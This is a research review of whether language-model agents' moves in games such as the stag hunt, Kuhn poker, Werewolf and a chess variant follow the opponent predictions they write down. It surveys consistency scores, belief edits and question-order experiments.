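# Do Language-Model Agents Act on the Opponent Models They Write Down?

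## What would it mean for a written opponent model to determine a move?

Opponent modelling means estimating what another player believes, wants or will do next, and using the estimate to choose one's own move. Poker players do it when they guess a rival's cards from the betting. Game-playing programs have done it for decades, usually with a table of counts or probabilities that a programmer connected to the code that picks the move. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now play games too, and they can write their estimate in words or numbers. That text is the agent's *stated opponent model*. No programmer connected it to the move in the same way, so it may determine the move, or it may only accompany a choice that the model reached on other grounds.

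### Playing a game through text

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on everything before it. To turn the model into a player, a researcher writes a program that describes the rules, payoffs and past rounds in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and picks a legal move out of the reply. The program plays that move, adds the result to the record and sends the next prompt. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) defines an agent as the model together with its prompts, the code that reads its moves and the way the model is run. Including the prompts matters in practice. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the small open model OLMo-2-13B chose its action without regard to the state of the hand at no more than 37% of decisions under one version of the prompt, and at every decision under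 a later version.

If a prompt asks only for a move, there is no stated opponent model. To get one, researchers build a *scaffold*, a set of prompts and program steps that make the language model produce particular outputs, such as a prediction about the opponent, along with its move. The prediction can appear in any of three places.

A written opponent model can come before the move in the same text. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) showed models a few worked examples in which a player goes through the other side's options, works out which one the other side will prefer, and then picks a reply. The model wrote freely until it reached a phrase announcing its action, after which the program allowed only legal moves. With these examples, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 found the best reply in all 35 simultaneous two-player games with two moves each.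 When only told to think step by step, it found the best reply in 17. The examples improved both the writing and the play, but the comparison doesn't show whether the play improved because of what the model wrote about the other player.

The prediction can also come from a separate query. Kingston and colleagues first ask the model for its move. In a second call, which contains the same game state and memory but not the move, they ask how likely the opponent is to hold each possible card. The stated belief cannot have produced the move, because the model wrote it afterwards. At most, both outputs reflect the same underlying estimate.

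Finally, the program can store the prediction in a profile and include it in later prompts. In the *Hypothetical Minds* agent (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always defect", and the program scores each one by the accuracy of its predictions. After each prediction, the score V changes by 0.3 × (r − V), where r is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. A score that starts at zero passes the threshold of 0.7 after four correct predictions in a row, and one wrong prediction then lowers it to about 0.23. The program adds the best hypothesis to the model's planning prompt. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) describes a version for rock-paper-scissors that stores sentences like "opponent counters my previous move".

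The stored profile looks closest to the older design, because the program guarantees that the hypothesis reaches the planning step. But the planning prompt in Hypothetical Minds also contains the memory of past events, so the model could plan from that raw record and ignore the hypothesis. The same holds for a prediction written just above a move, because everything the prediction was based on is still in the context.

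### Best response in a stag hunt

A *best response* is the move with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the other player. Take a stag hunt, a standard game about trust. Two hunters choose at the same time. Stag pays 3 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Hare always pays 1. Let q be the probability that the other hunts stag. Then

expected payoff of Stag = 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

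expected payoff of Hare = 1

so Stag is the best response when 3q exceeds 1, that is, when q is above one third. At exactly one third the two moves tie.

Suppose an agent writes that q is 0.6 and hunts stag. Its expected payoff is 1.8, compared with 1 for Hare. If an experimenter changes the 0.6 to 0.5, Stag is still worth 1.5, so the agent should not switch. If the experimenter changes it to 0.2, Stag is worth only 0.6 and the agent should switch to Hare. An agent's continuing to hunt stag at 0.5 is therefore not evidence that it ignores its belief. An agent that switches to Hare at 0.5 has reacted to the new number, but the payoffs don't justify the switch. A useful experiment needs an edit that crosses the threshold as well as one that doesn't.

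A good move is weak evidence of an accurate belief, because every belief on the same side of the threshold makes the same move best. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) make this point in *Beyond Successful Play* about a two-move game of hide-and-seek, where the threshold is one half. In the stag hunt, Stag is the better move whether the belief is 0.4 or 0.95.

The threshold also depends on the agent's goal. One third is right for a player who cares only about its own expected payoff. If it cared equally about the other hunter's payoff, the expected joint payoff would be 1 + 5q for Stag and 2 − q for Hare, and the threshold would fall to one sixth. Such an agent would be right to keep hunting stag when q is 0.2. An experiment designed to detect agents that ignore their beliefs has to state the goal in the prompt, or it will wrongly include some cooperative agents that are acting on theirs.

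### Two paths, one transcript

If the written prediction determines the move, the agent's play follows a chain:

history → prediction → best response → move

Xie and colleagues set out this chain, with the round's payoff as a further link, to score the forecast, the choice and the outcome separately. They do not claim that a language model works this way internally. The history here is the record of both players' moves and the agent's payoffs in completed rounds.

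On the rival path, the history leads straight to the move, and it leads separately to the prediction:

history → move

history → prediction

The prediction is then a by-product. It may be a good one, since it draws on the same record, but the agent would have played the same move if it had written a different prediction. When the agent presents such a prediction as its reason for the move, the stated reason is a *post hoc rationalisation*, fitted to a choice already made on other grounds.

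Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew the same distinction for arithmetic and logic problems. They examined how the instruction and the written reasoning steps affect the answer. If the instruction affects the answer only through the steps, the structure is a causal chain, and the model is reasoning. If the instruction causes both the steps and the answer, with no causal link between the two, the structure is a common cause, and the model is, in their word, explaining. To tell these apart, they corrupted the steps while leaving the instruction alone, then added a false hint to the instruction while leaving the steps alone. GPT-3.5-turbo showed both structures, depending on the task. On school word problems, corrupted steps cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and a false hint had no significant effect. On sums of long numbers, corrupted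 steps cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while a false hint cut it to 22.8%.

A model can also mix reasoning and explaining. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the analysis to models trained to reason at length. They classed DeepSeek-R1 as a causal chain on five of six tasks, but GPT-4 on only two of its six. They also hold that any language model is "most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining", because each token can depend on all the earlier ones. A written opponent model can therefore determine a move to a greater or lesser degree, since some of the history's influence on the move may pass through the written prediction while the rest bypasses it.

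These experiments did not involve games. In Bao and colleagues' ideal case, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning steps. That condition needs adjusting for games, because a player who writes only "q = 0.6" must still consult the payoffs in the prompt before choosing. At that value, Stag is the better move in one game, but Hare may be better in another. So the chain allows the payoffs to affect the move directly, but the record of past rounds may affect it only through the prediction.

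The transcript often doesn't show which of the two paths an agent took. Suppose the other hunter chose Stag in six of the last ten rounds, including the latest. One agent counts the rounds, writes 0.6, compares 1.8 with 1 and chooses Stag. Another agent copies the other hunter's last move and, when the scaffold prompts it for a probability, reports the frequency, 0.6. Both transcripts read "0.6, Stag".

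Transcripts will eventually distinguish the copying agent from the chain, because at some point the other hunter will choose Hare in a round where the count still favours Stag. But if the history fixes the prediction, it also fixes the best response to that prediction, so a different rule that goes straight from history to move can match the chain in every round of every game. No number of transcripts can distinguish that rule from the chain. The equivalence is exact for a model that always emits its most probable token. When a model samples its tokens at random, the same history may yield a prediction of 0.6 on one run and 0.2 on the next, and a move that varies with the prediction is some evidence for the chain. Even then, an earlier sentence in the *reasoning trace*, the text a model generates before its final answer, may have influenced both the prediction and the move.

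Xie and colleagues caution that later parts of a reply can draw on earlier ones, but that the order of writing does not show that they did, so a prediction written before a move may not have determined it. A *belief edit* separates the paths by changing the stated opponent model while holding the game, the history and the payoffs fixed, then observing what the agent does. If 0.2 replaces 0.6, the agent that counts and compares should switch to Hare, while the agent that copies the last move will keep hunting stag.

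### Why readers of an agent's reasoning should care

People already treat written opponent models as evidence of why an agent plays as it does. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 forecast their opponent's next step each turn on an escalation ladder, where a strategic nuclear threat is 850 points and strategic nuclear war is 1,000. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. *AI Arms and Influence* credits all three with "remarkably perceptive" assessments of their opponents, including one that describes the rival state as a systematic bluffer. If that judgement drove the next move, a reader can use it to explain an escalation, expect the agent to act differently once the rival stops bluffing, and fairly call the *play* perceptive. If the judgement did not affect the move, the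 explanation is wrong, the prediction about the agent has no basis, and only the commentary deserves the praise. Accurate forecasts do not show which is true, because an agent could produce them in either case.

### Four questions to keep apart

A stated belief of 0.6 is accurate if the other hunter chooses Stag about six times in ten. Whether the agent's move fits that belief is usually measured by *belief-action consistency*, which compares two outputs of the same agent and records how often the chosen move is a best response to the stated belief. Kingston and colleagues point out that accuracy and consistency can fail independently. A hunter who writes 0.2 and takes the hare has acted consistently even if its partner was almost certain to hunt stag.

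Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a model that predicted its opponent's moves accurately but did not play accordingly. They had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, and used a separate prompt to ask what the opponent would do next. Llama-2 70B predicted the next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it earned 0.97 points a round less than perfect play, about the same shortfall as choosing at random. Best responses to its own predictions would have earned only 0.05 points a round less than perfect play. They argue that an observer can assume a person who expects "Rock" will play Paper, but that this has to be shown for language models.

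Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but newer models show a similar gap. *EnactToM* (2026) tested seven frontier models on tasks that require agents to coordinate in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of questions about beliefs correctly on average, and none scored above zero on a measure that requires repeated success at the task itself. This gap is harder to interpret than the one in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent can fail a long task for many reasons unrelated to using a belief, whereas playing Paper against Rock takes one step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless concludes more generally that models' verbal predictions are not a consistent guide to their actions.

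A poor fit is also ambiguous. Kingston and colleagues note that when the belief and the move come from separate calls, a mismatch may mean that the agent ignored its stated belief or that it acted on a different, unstated one. A good fit can arise even when the belief has no influence on the move, as with the copying hunter. Only an intervention can show whether changing the belief changes the move. Even if it does, the move may still fit the belief poorly. For example, an agent that abandons Stag whenever someone lowers the number in its stated belief, even from 0.6 to 0.5, responds to that belief but misuses it.

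The remaining question is whether the belief reflects *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict them. The 0.6 could come from such an inference or from a tally of past rounds, and the best response is the same either way. Riemer and colleagues observe that a system can predict another agent perfectly without any description of its mental state, for instance by relying on something that happens to correlate with it, and they doubt that the difference matters in practice so long as the agent adapts well. Xie and colleagues require more before they attribute theory of mind, including tasks in which belief-based and simpler strategies lead to different actions. The stag hunt can provide such a task. If the agent learns that the other hunter has just received a false message saying the agent will go for the hare, a tally of past rounds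 stays at 0.6, but an agent that models what the other hunter now expects should lower its estimate before the other hunter moves again.

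## How often do agents' moves fit the predictions they state?

Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, playing a small repeated game, predicted that its opponent would keep alternating between two moves but failed to act on the prediction. One case doesn't show how common the failure is, so Kingston and colleagues built a score for belief-action consistency that a program can compute at every decision in a game. They applied it to about 1.2 million decisions by three small open models. They know of no earlier study that compares an agent's move with the best response to the agent's own stated belief.

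### Scoring one decision

Kuhn poker is small enough to show the steps. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and gets one card, and the higher card wins unless somebody folds. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and its opponent bets one more chip. If the agent folds, it loses the chip it has already put in. If it calls, it gains two chips against the Jack and loses two against the King. Let p be the probability that the opponent holds the Jack. Then

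expected payoff of calling = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

expected payoff of folding = −1

so calling is better when p is above one quarter.

The program takes the agent's stated probabilities for the opponent's possible cards and uses them to compute the expected payoff of each legal move. The move or moves with the highest expected payoff form the best-response set, and the agent's decision counts as consistent if it is in that set. An agent that states a probability of 0.4 for the Jack should call, because calling loses 0.4 chips on average and folding loses 1, so a fold would count as inconsistent. At a probability of exactly 0.25, calling and folding tie, so either counts as consistent.

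Many decisions come earlier in a hand, when the value of a move depends on what both players do afterwards. For these decisions, Kingston and colleagues assume that later play follows CFR+, an algorithm that improves a strategy through repeated self-play until neither player could gain much by switching strategies. This assumption makes the score computable, but it can penalise sensible play. If an opponent always bets, a move that exploits this habit may fall outside the best-response set even though it fits the agent's belief about the opponent's card.

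An agent that picks its moves at random will also pass some of the time. With the Queen in hand and p at 0.4, one of the two legal moves is a best response, so the chance level is 0.5. In Liar's Dice, where players make rising bids about hidden dice, as many as 12 moves can be legal, and a random one is a best response only about 12% of the time. Raw shares from the two games therefore mean different things. The usual correction is

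corrected consistency = (share − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

which gives 0 for an agent at the chance level and 1 for an agent that always best-responds. Qwen2.5-14B, the most consistent of the three models, had a share of 0.528 against a chance level of 0.376:

(0.528 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.152 / 0.624 ≈ 0.24

An agent that best-responded at 24% of its decisions and chose at random at the rest would get about the same result, though nothing suggests that Qwen plays this way.

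Correcting for chance can change which game an agent looks more consistent in. The share of Qwen's moves that fit its stated predictions was 0.63 in Kuhn poker and 0.44 in Liar's Dice, but the chance levels were 0.50 and 0.14. After correction, the scores are 0.26 for Kuhn poker and about 0.35 for Liar's Dice.

### Three small models in five games

The other two models were OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Besides Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, the models played Leduc poker, which adds a public card and a second round of betting; a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which both players bid at the same time; and Dark Hex, a board game that hides the rival's stones, on a two-by-two board. They faced four opponents in each game. One always bet, one was trained by playing against itself, and one played the CFR+ strategy. The fourth computed the probabilities of the possible hidden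 states and played the best response to them, except in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, where it used a fixed strategy.

Each pairing of game and opponent ran for ten sets of 1,000 hands. The models had no memory of earlier hands and ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most probable token. The belief came from the separate query described earlier.

Kingston and colleagues leave out pairings in which the model met too few different situations, or in which its move and its belief stayed the same across all of them. That left 14 of the 20 pairings for Qwen and Mistral and 13 for OLMo. All the excluded pairings were in Goofspiel and Dark Hex.

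| Model | Share on best responses | Chance level | Corrected | Margin over chance where the move responds to the situation | Games behind that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.528 | 0.376 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Kuhn, Leduc, Liar's Dice |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.431 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0.17 | Kuhn |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.390 | 0.361 | 0.05 | −0.04 | Liar's Dice |

The margin in the fifth column is share minus chance, but subtracting the third column from the second doesn't give it, because the margins and the shares to their left were calculated differently. For the shares, the program added up the probability that the model gave to moves in the best-response set. For the margins, it checked the move the model actually played, and used only pairings in which the model's move usually varied with the situation.

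The margins also can't be used to rank the three models, because each comes from a different set of games. Twelve pairings met the condition for Qwen, but only the four in Kuhn poker did for Mistral, and only the four in Liar's Dice did for OLMo. In Kuhn poker, Mistral's moves fitted its stated beliefs slightly more often than Qwen's did, at 67% against 63%. In Liar's Dice, OLMo's moves fitted its stated beliefs 9% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random play.

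An agent's moves could fit its stated belief more often than chance simply because it plays well, without using that belief. Kingston and colleagues also checked the moves against the best response to the belief that Bayes' rule would give if the opponent played the CFR+ strategy. Pooled over games, Qwen's margin above chance was 0.18 for its stated belief and 0.19 for the computed one. If the stated belief guided the moves, they should fit it better than a belief the model never wrote. This holds in Kuhn poker, where 0.63 of Qwen's moves fit the stated belief and 0.52 fit the computed one, but not in Leduc poker, where the figures are 0.62 and 0.66.

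Near-ties do not explain the low scores. When the program also accepted moves within 0.01 payoff units of the best, Qwen's pooled margin fell from 0.18 to 0.15, Mistral's rose from 0.07 to 0.10, and OLMo's stayed just below zero. Adding two kinds of memory left Qwen's corrected score about where it started. A running summary of past hands halved the score to 0.12, and adding a transcript of recent hands as well brought it back to 0.25.

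### When the move never varies

Suppose a hunter in the stag hunt always chooses Stag, and in eight rounds out of ten it writes a probability above one third that the other hunter will do the same. Its share is 0.8 and the chance level is 0.5, so its corrected consistency is 0.6, far above anything in the table. Yet its moves have no connection with its stated beliefs, and the score reflects only how often those beliefs happen to favor Stag.

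In Goofspiel, Qwen and OLMo each had only one pairing that counted, and in it each model made the same move whenever it had the same legal moves. Qwen scored 0.65 and OLMo scored 0.00. We can't tell from these scores whether either model uses its beliefs. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the chance level assumes a player who varies its moves at random.

Such rigid play was common. In 38 pairings of model, game and opponent, the situations varied and so did the CFR+ strategy's move. The language model's move never changed in 10 of these pairings, and in 20 more it stayed the same within some groups of situations. Raising the temperature to 0.2, which lets the model sometimes pick a less probable token, cut the number of completely rigid pairings from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. Those counts include games where the CFR+ strategy is rigid too. The consistency shares changed little, ranging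 from 0.402 to 0.535, but OLMo overtook Mistral. The models' order at temperature 0 is therefore too fragile to support a claim about which model follows its beliefs more closely.

Kingston and colleagues also reversed the order in which the prompt listed the legal moves. In most games the models largely kept to the same move. In Liar's Dice, however, Mistral chose neither the same bid nor the bid in the same list position at 90% of the decisions compared, and OLMo did so at 76%. The order of the list carries no information about the opponent's die, so something other than the models' beliefs about the die was deciding many of those bids.

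### Two queries, two descriptions of the opponent

Low agreement may also come from a difference between the queries. The query for a belief includes an instruction to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, but the query for a move doesn't describe the opponent.

The agent with the Queen may imagine one opponent when it states a prediction and another when it chooses a move. Told that its opponent makes no mistakes, it may reason that such a player seldom bets with a Jack, and state a 0.2 probability that the opponent holds the Jack. Asked only for a move, it may expect a looser player who bets with anything, put that probability at 0.5, and call. Calling is right at 0.5 and wrong at 0.2, so the program records an inconsistency, even though each answer is reasonable for the opponent the agent had in mind.

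The belief query also explains how to update probabilities in three steps, which the model isn't given when choosing its move, so the query partly measures how well the model follows those instructions. In Kuhn poker, the belief query has 422 words and the move query has 232. Kingston and colleagues name the difference in framing as the main alternative explanation for the low agreement and plan to collect new data with matched prompts. Until then, the shares show how often an agent's two answers agree under these particular prompts, but not whether the agent had an opponent model and ignored it.

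### Stronger models

Models of 12 to 14 billion parameters are far from the current frontier, and larger models' decisions fit their stated beliefs much more closely in a simpler setting. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains. One was the party game Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles talk and vote, and most try to find and eliminate the werewolves. The model read the transcript of a finished game from the viewpoint of a player who was not a werewolf, then answered 16 separate prompts about one suspect. It estimated the probability that the suspect was a werewolf in three of them and made decisions in the other 13, such as whether to vote the suspect out if this were the last round.

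Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model that explains all 16 answers in each case with a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief. They inferred that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured accuracy by concordance, the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Highly capable language models reached 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and weak ones scored much lower. For the best models, predictions from a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other answers combined.

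Concordance measures only the order of an agent's decisions, so it is more lenient than a best-response test. An agent that accepts a bet only when its belief exceeds 0.6 would have perfect concordance, yet it would turn down good bets if the payoffs put the threshold at one third. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether models switch at the right threshold. Some of their prompts offered a bet that gains two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't, which gives the same one-third threshold as the stag hunt. Others expressed the same trade-off as a stated cut-off or as penalties for two kinds of error. Of three models they compared in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra switched closest to the instructed thresholds. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt called the decision a bet.

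These results make it unlikely that loose agreement is a general property of language models. They do not overturn the results from the five games, because strength is only one of the differences. The Werewolf transcripts were fixed, and each question required one decision, with no later moves to plan for. The good fit also isn't evidence that the written probability determines the vote, because the model answered each prompt separately and the voting prompt did not include its stated probability.

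Asking for the belief and the move in separate prompts can also cause mismatches. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Decisions were generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from probabilities that followed a different attempt. When an experiment has a model reason separately about the belief and the move, some mismatches may therefore arise because the two attempts reached different beliefs.

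### Other ways of counting agreement

In another test with Werewolf, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' moves with a belief they had not formed themselves. The model deepseek-chat played all nine players in each game, three werewolves and six on the good side. A separate program estimated the probabilities of each player's role and updated them after every claim, vote or death, using hand-set weights. In some games, the program added its top suspects to the agents' prompts, labeled as a subjective signal, which makes them a supplied belief in this report's terms. When both sides received this signal, the agents' moves targeted the program's top suspect 20.7% of the time.

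The two sides differed widely around that average. The match rate was 37.0% when only the good side saw the program's suspicions and 9.2% when only the werewolves did. Werewolves know their teammates, so the top werewolf suspect in a werewolf's prompt will usually be a fellow werewolf. It has good reason to spare that player, so many of its mismatches are probably good moves. On the good side, following the list would have helped only a little. In the games where only the good side saw the list, the program gave real werewolves an average of just 0.043 more probability than everybody else, so an agent that voted for the second name was hardly going against the evidence.

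In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the good side still won more often with the supplied list of suspects (39.0%) than without it (20.5%). But it did better when only the werewolves saw the list (31.3%) than when only its own members did (25.3%), which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from better guesses about who is a werewolf. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. They also call the match rate a lower bound on how much agents use the list, since it can rule out targets or make an agent more cautious. The witch, a good-side player who can poison one person, did so in 29 of the 200 games without the list and in 11 with it, and the number of good-side players poisoned fell from 22 to 4, though these counts are small. Telling agents more forcefully to follow the list raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%, and the good side won no more often.

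*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes an even looser comparison, between a poker move and all of the agent's written reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rated how well the two agreed on a scale from 0 to 2, using 20 reasoning traces per model. In Leduc poker, the average ratings ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.87 for GPT-4.1-mini, which was rating its own play. In Limit Texas Hold'em, they ranged from 1.60 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini. In one mismatch, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten made a poor hand and that folding was best, but then raised.

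Reasoning can be rated highly for agreeing with a move without mentioning the opponent. For example, "my hand is weak, so I fold" agrees with a fold but contains no prediction about the other player. The reasoning can also be false. The judge also rated how well the reasoning matched the facts of the game, and in Leduc poker Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 0.18 on this measure, compared with 1.53 for agreement with its moves. In one hand, GPT-4o described a king and a ten as weak and favored folding, although an equity calculator gave the hand about a 60% share of the pot.

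*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) is further from opponent modelling, because it tests whether models can predict their own role-play. In its trust game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may return some of it. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 how traits such as age or openness would affect the sum that people send. Then they had the same models play 50 invented people and compared the predicted order with the order in the simulated payments. The stated beliefs are about the person the model plays, so they don't make any particular payment a best response. A mismatch means only that the model predicted its own role-play incorrectly.

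The study does show that the result can depend heavily on how the question is asked. For the effect of age, Llama 3.1 70B got the order backwards (a correlation of −1) when asked about trust in general. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the prompt included the rules of the game, and to 1 when the question asked for dollar amounts. Across nine traits, the typical correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and type of question. Chance can also affect the result, because a trait with only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, gives a correlation of either 1 or −1, and a random guess would get 1 half the time.

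| Study | Whose prediction | What counts as a fit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston and colleagues | The agent's own, about the opponent's hidden state | The move is in the best-response set | 0.39 to 0.53, with chance at 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Smolin and Wilder | The model's own, about an unknown fact | One inferred belief puts the answers in the right order | 0.8 to 0.95 in capable models, with chance at 0.5 |
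| Gao and colleagues | A program's, shown to the agent | The move targets the top suspect | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Dai and colleagues | The agent's own reasoning about the hand | A language model's rating | 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2 |
| Mannekote and colleagues | The model's own, about people it will play | Predicted and simulated orders correlate | Median of 0.00 to 0.83 |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable across games, so they don't show that poker players are more consistent than Werewolf players. Kingston and colleagues warn against comparing their shares with the 0.21 from Werewolf, because a best-response set can contain several moves, while an exact match allows only one. With eight other players alive, a random vote would hit the top suspect one time in eight. The poker ratings can't be converted into a share, because an average of 1.5 could mean that half the traces agreed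 fully with the move and half partly, or that three quarters agreed fully and the rest contradicted it.

### A good fit to a wrong belief

None of these scores depends on whether the stated belief is correct. In the five games, the three models stated poor beliefs. Kingston and colleagues measured how much probability would have to shift between possibilities for a stated belief to match the one computed from the CFR+ strategy. The average was 0.250 to 0.288, while keeping the initial odds and never updating them would have required a shift of only 0.167 to 0.180. The models' moves fit the more accurate beliefs no more reliably than the less accurate ones.

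An agent's moves can fit its stated predictions even when those predictions are very inaccurate. Joshi (2026), *Confident at the moment of action*, used a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. Each turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces to which it had given a probability of at least one half. If those probabilities were right, each capture would be an excellent move, with at least an even chance of winning the game immediately. Only one of the 62 pieces was royal, with none among the 22 captured in a first batch of games and one among the 40 in a second.

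The captures fit the stated beliefs, but those beliefs were almost always wrong. It is less clear whether the beliefs prompted the captures, because taking a piece is often worthwhile in chess anyway. The count also overstates how badly the model tracked the royal piece in general, because a piece left open to capture is less likely than most to be the one the opponent must protect. For that reason, Joshi separately measured belief quality on all turns.

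A follow-up study, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), tested how stable the finding was. It compared the squared error of the stated probabilities across turns with the error from spreading probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. In new games under the old set-up, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's error was again higher than that of the even spread, this time by 0.053. A rebuilt set-up, run on the same day with the same model name, reduced that gap by 0.043. Several parts of the set-up changed at once, so the cause of the reduction remains unknown.

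The form of the question alone could change the stated belief. When the prompt listed the opponent's pieces and asked for a probability for each, reordering the list shifted about 18 percentage points of probability between them on average. In the Kuhn poker example, a shift of that size could lower the probability of the Jack from 0.35 to 0.17 and change the best response from calling to folding, with no change in the game. The next Gemini model Joshi tested, Gemini 3.7, did slightly better than the even spread under the rebuilt set-up, by 0.010 to 0.013. Because Gemini 3.7 is from a different product tier as well as a later release, the reversal doesn't show that newer models track hidden pieces better, but it does limit the 1-in-62 result to one model and one set-up.

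## Could the prediction be fitted to the move instead of the move to the prediction?

The captures in Joshi's chess games matched Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated beliefs, and those beliefs may have prompted the captures. But the model may instead have chosen a capture first and then stated a probability that justified it, or something in the position may have made both the capture look attractive and the piece look royal. All three explanations would produce the same transcript and the same consistency score.

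### Three explanations and the order of the questions

Two of these explanations are the paths described earlier: the prediction determines the move, or the history leads to each separately. In the remaining one, the arrow runs backwards:

move → prediction

A hunter might pick Stag for an unrelated reason, such as its being listed first, and then write a prediction of 0.6 because one below one third would make the choice look like a mistake.

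Reversing the order of the questions helps tell the three explanations apart. An experimenter can run the same rounds twice, asking for the prediction first in one run and the move first in the other. In each run, the agent writes both answers in one text, so the second can draw on the first.

| Explanation | What should happen when the move comes first |
|---|---|
| The prediction produces the move | The moves change, and they fit the predictions less often |
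| The move produces the prediction | The predictions change, and they fit the moves more often |
| The history produces both | Moves, predictions and agreement stay the same |

An agent can base its move on its prediction when it writes the prediction first, and write a prediction that justifies its move when it moves first. Moves and predictions could then agree often in either order, so the experimenter has to compare the moves and predictions themselves across the two orders, as well as how often they agree.

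Even if the agent makes the same moves whether it writes its prediction before or after choosing, a belief may still influence them. A person may form an estimate before being asked for it, choose on that basis, and report it when asked. A language model might do something similar. The estimate would then determine the move in either order, but the written prediction would not. A change in the moves would also be ambiguous, because a question about the other hunter may make the agent think harder about that hunter's incentives, whatever number it writes.

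Some designs rule out one or more directions from the start. Kingston and colleagues' separate calls, for example, prevent either text from influencing the other. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes an agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-3B, that makes two kinds of guess about its opponent at different times. Before it moves, it guesses the opponent's persona, such as "patient" or "urgent" in a bargaining game. After it has moved and the opponent has replied, a separate prompt has the same model calculate how probable that reply was:

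score of the guessed persona = log p(reply | history, own move, own private information, guessed persona)

The persona guess can influence the agent's move, but the prediction of the reply can't, because it is calculated partly from that move. The prediction can affect only later play, since training uses its score to improve the persona guesses.

A prediction that depends on the agent's own move need not be a rationalisation. In Kuhn poker a player can fold only after a bet, so a good forecast of the opponent's reply depends on whether the agent has just bet. In the stag hunt, however, the hunters choose at the same time, so an agent that raises its estimate of the probability that the other hunter will choose Stag from 0.2 to 0.6 after choosing Stag itself has received no new information from the other hunter. The revision needs some other explanation.

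### People who state beliefs and then contradict them

Experimental economists have faced this problem with human players. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-person games with three moves each, and asked them what they expected their opponents to do. The players' moves were largely inconsistent with their stated beliefs. According to the 2004 version of the paper, players failed to best respond to those beliefs in almost half of the games.

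A random choice among three moves would be a best response about a third of the time, so a success rate of one half gives a corrected consistency of about 0.25. This is close to the 0.24 for Qwen2.5-14B in Kingston and colleagues' data. The games are too different to rank people against models, but loose agreement between beliefs and moves is clearly not unique to small language models.

The players' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves did. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when choosing. If they had fitted their predictions to their moves, the two should have agreed more closely. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also varied the order of the tasks between groups and found that stating beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later moves, though the players may have formed their expectations before anyone asked.

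In *Biases in Beliefs*, Bauer and Wolff (2018) found signs that players' moves influenced their stated beliefs. In their main game, two players each pick one of four boxes, and both win €7 if they pick different ones. The best response is the box the other player is least likely to pick. The 145 participants played 24 rounds with changing partners and no feedback, and stated a belief right after each choice.

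Bauer and Wolff worded the belief question in three ways, asking some participants about their matched partner, others about a participant who was not their partner, and the rest about all the other participants. Since partners were matched at random, a player with no bias would give the same answer to all three.

| Who the question was about | Probability put on the player's own box | Best responses | Worst responses |
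|---|---|---|---|
| The matched partner | 15.9% | 71.5% | 17.1% |
| A participant who was not the partner | 20.5% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| All other participants | 23.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

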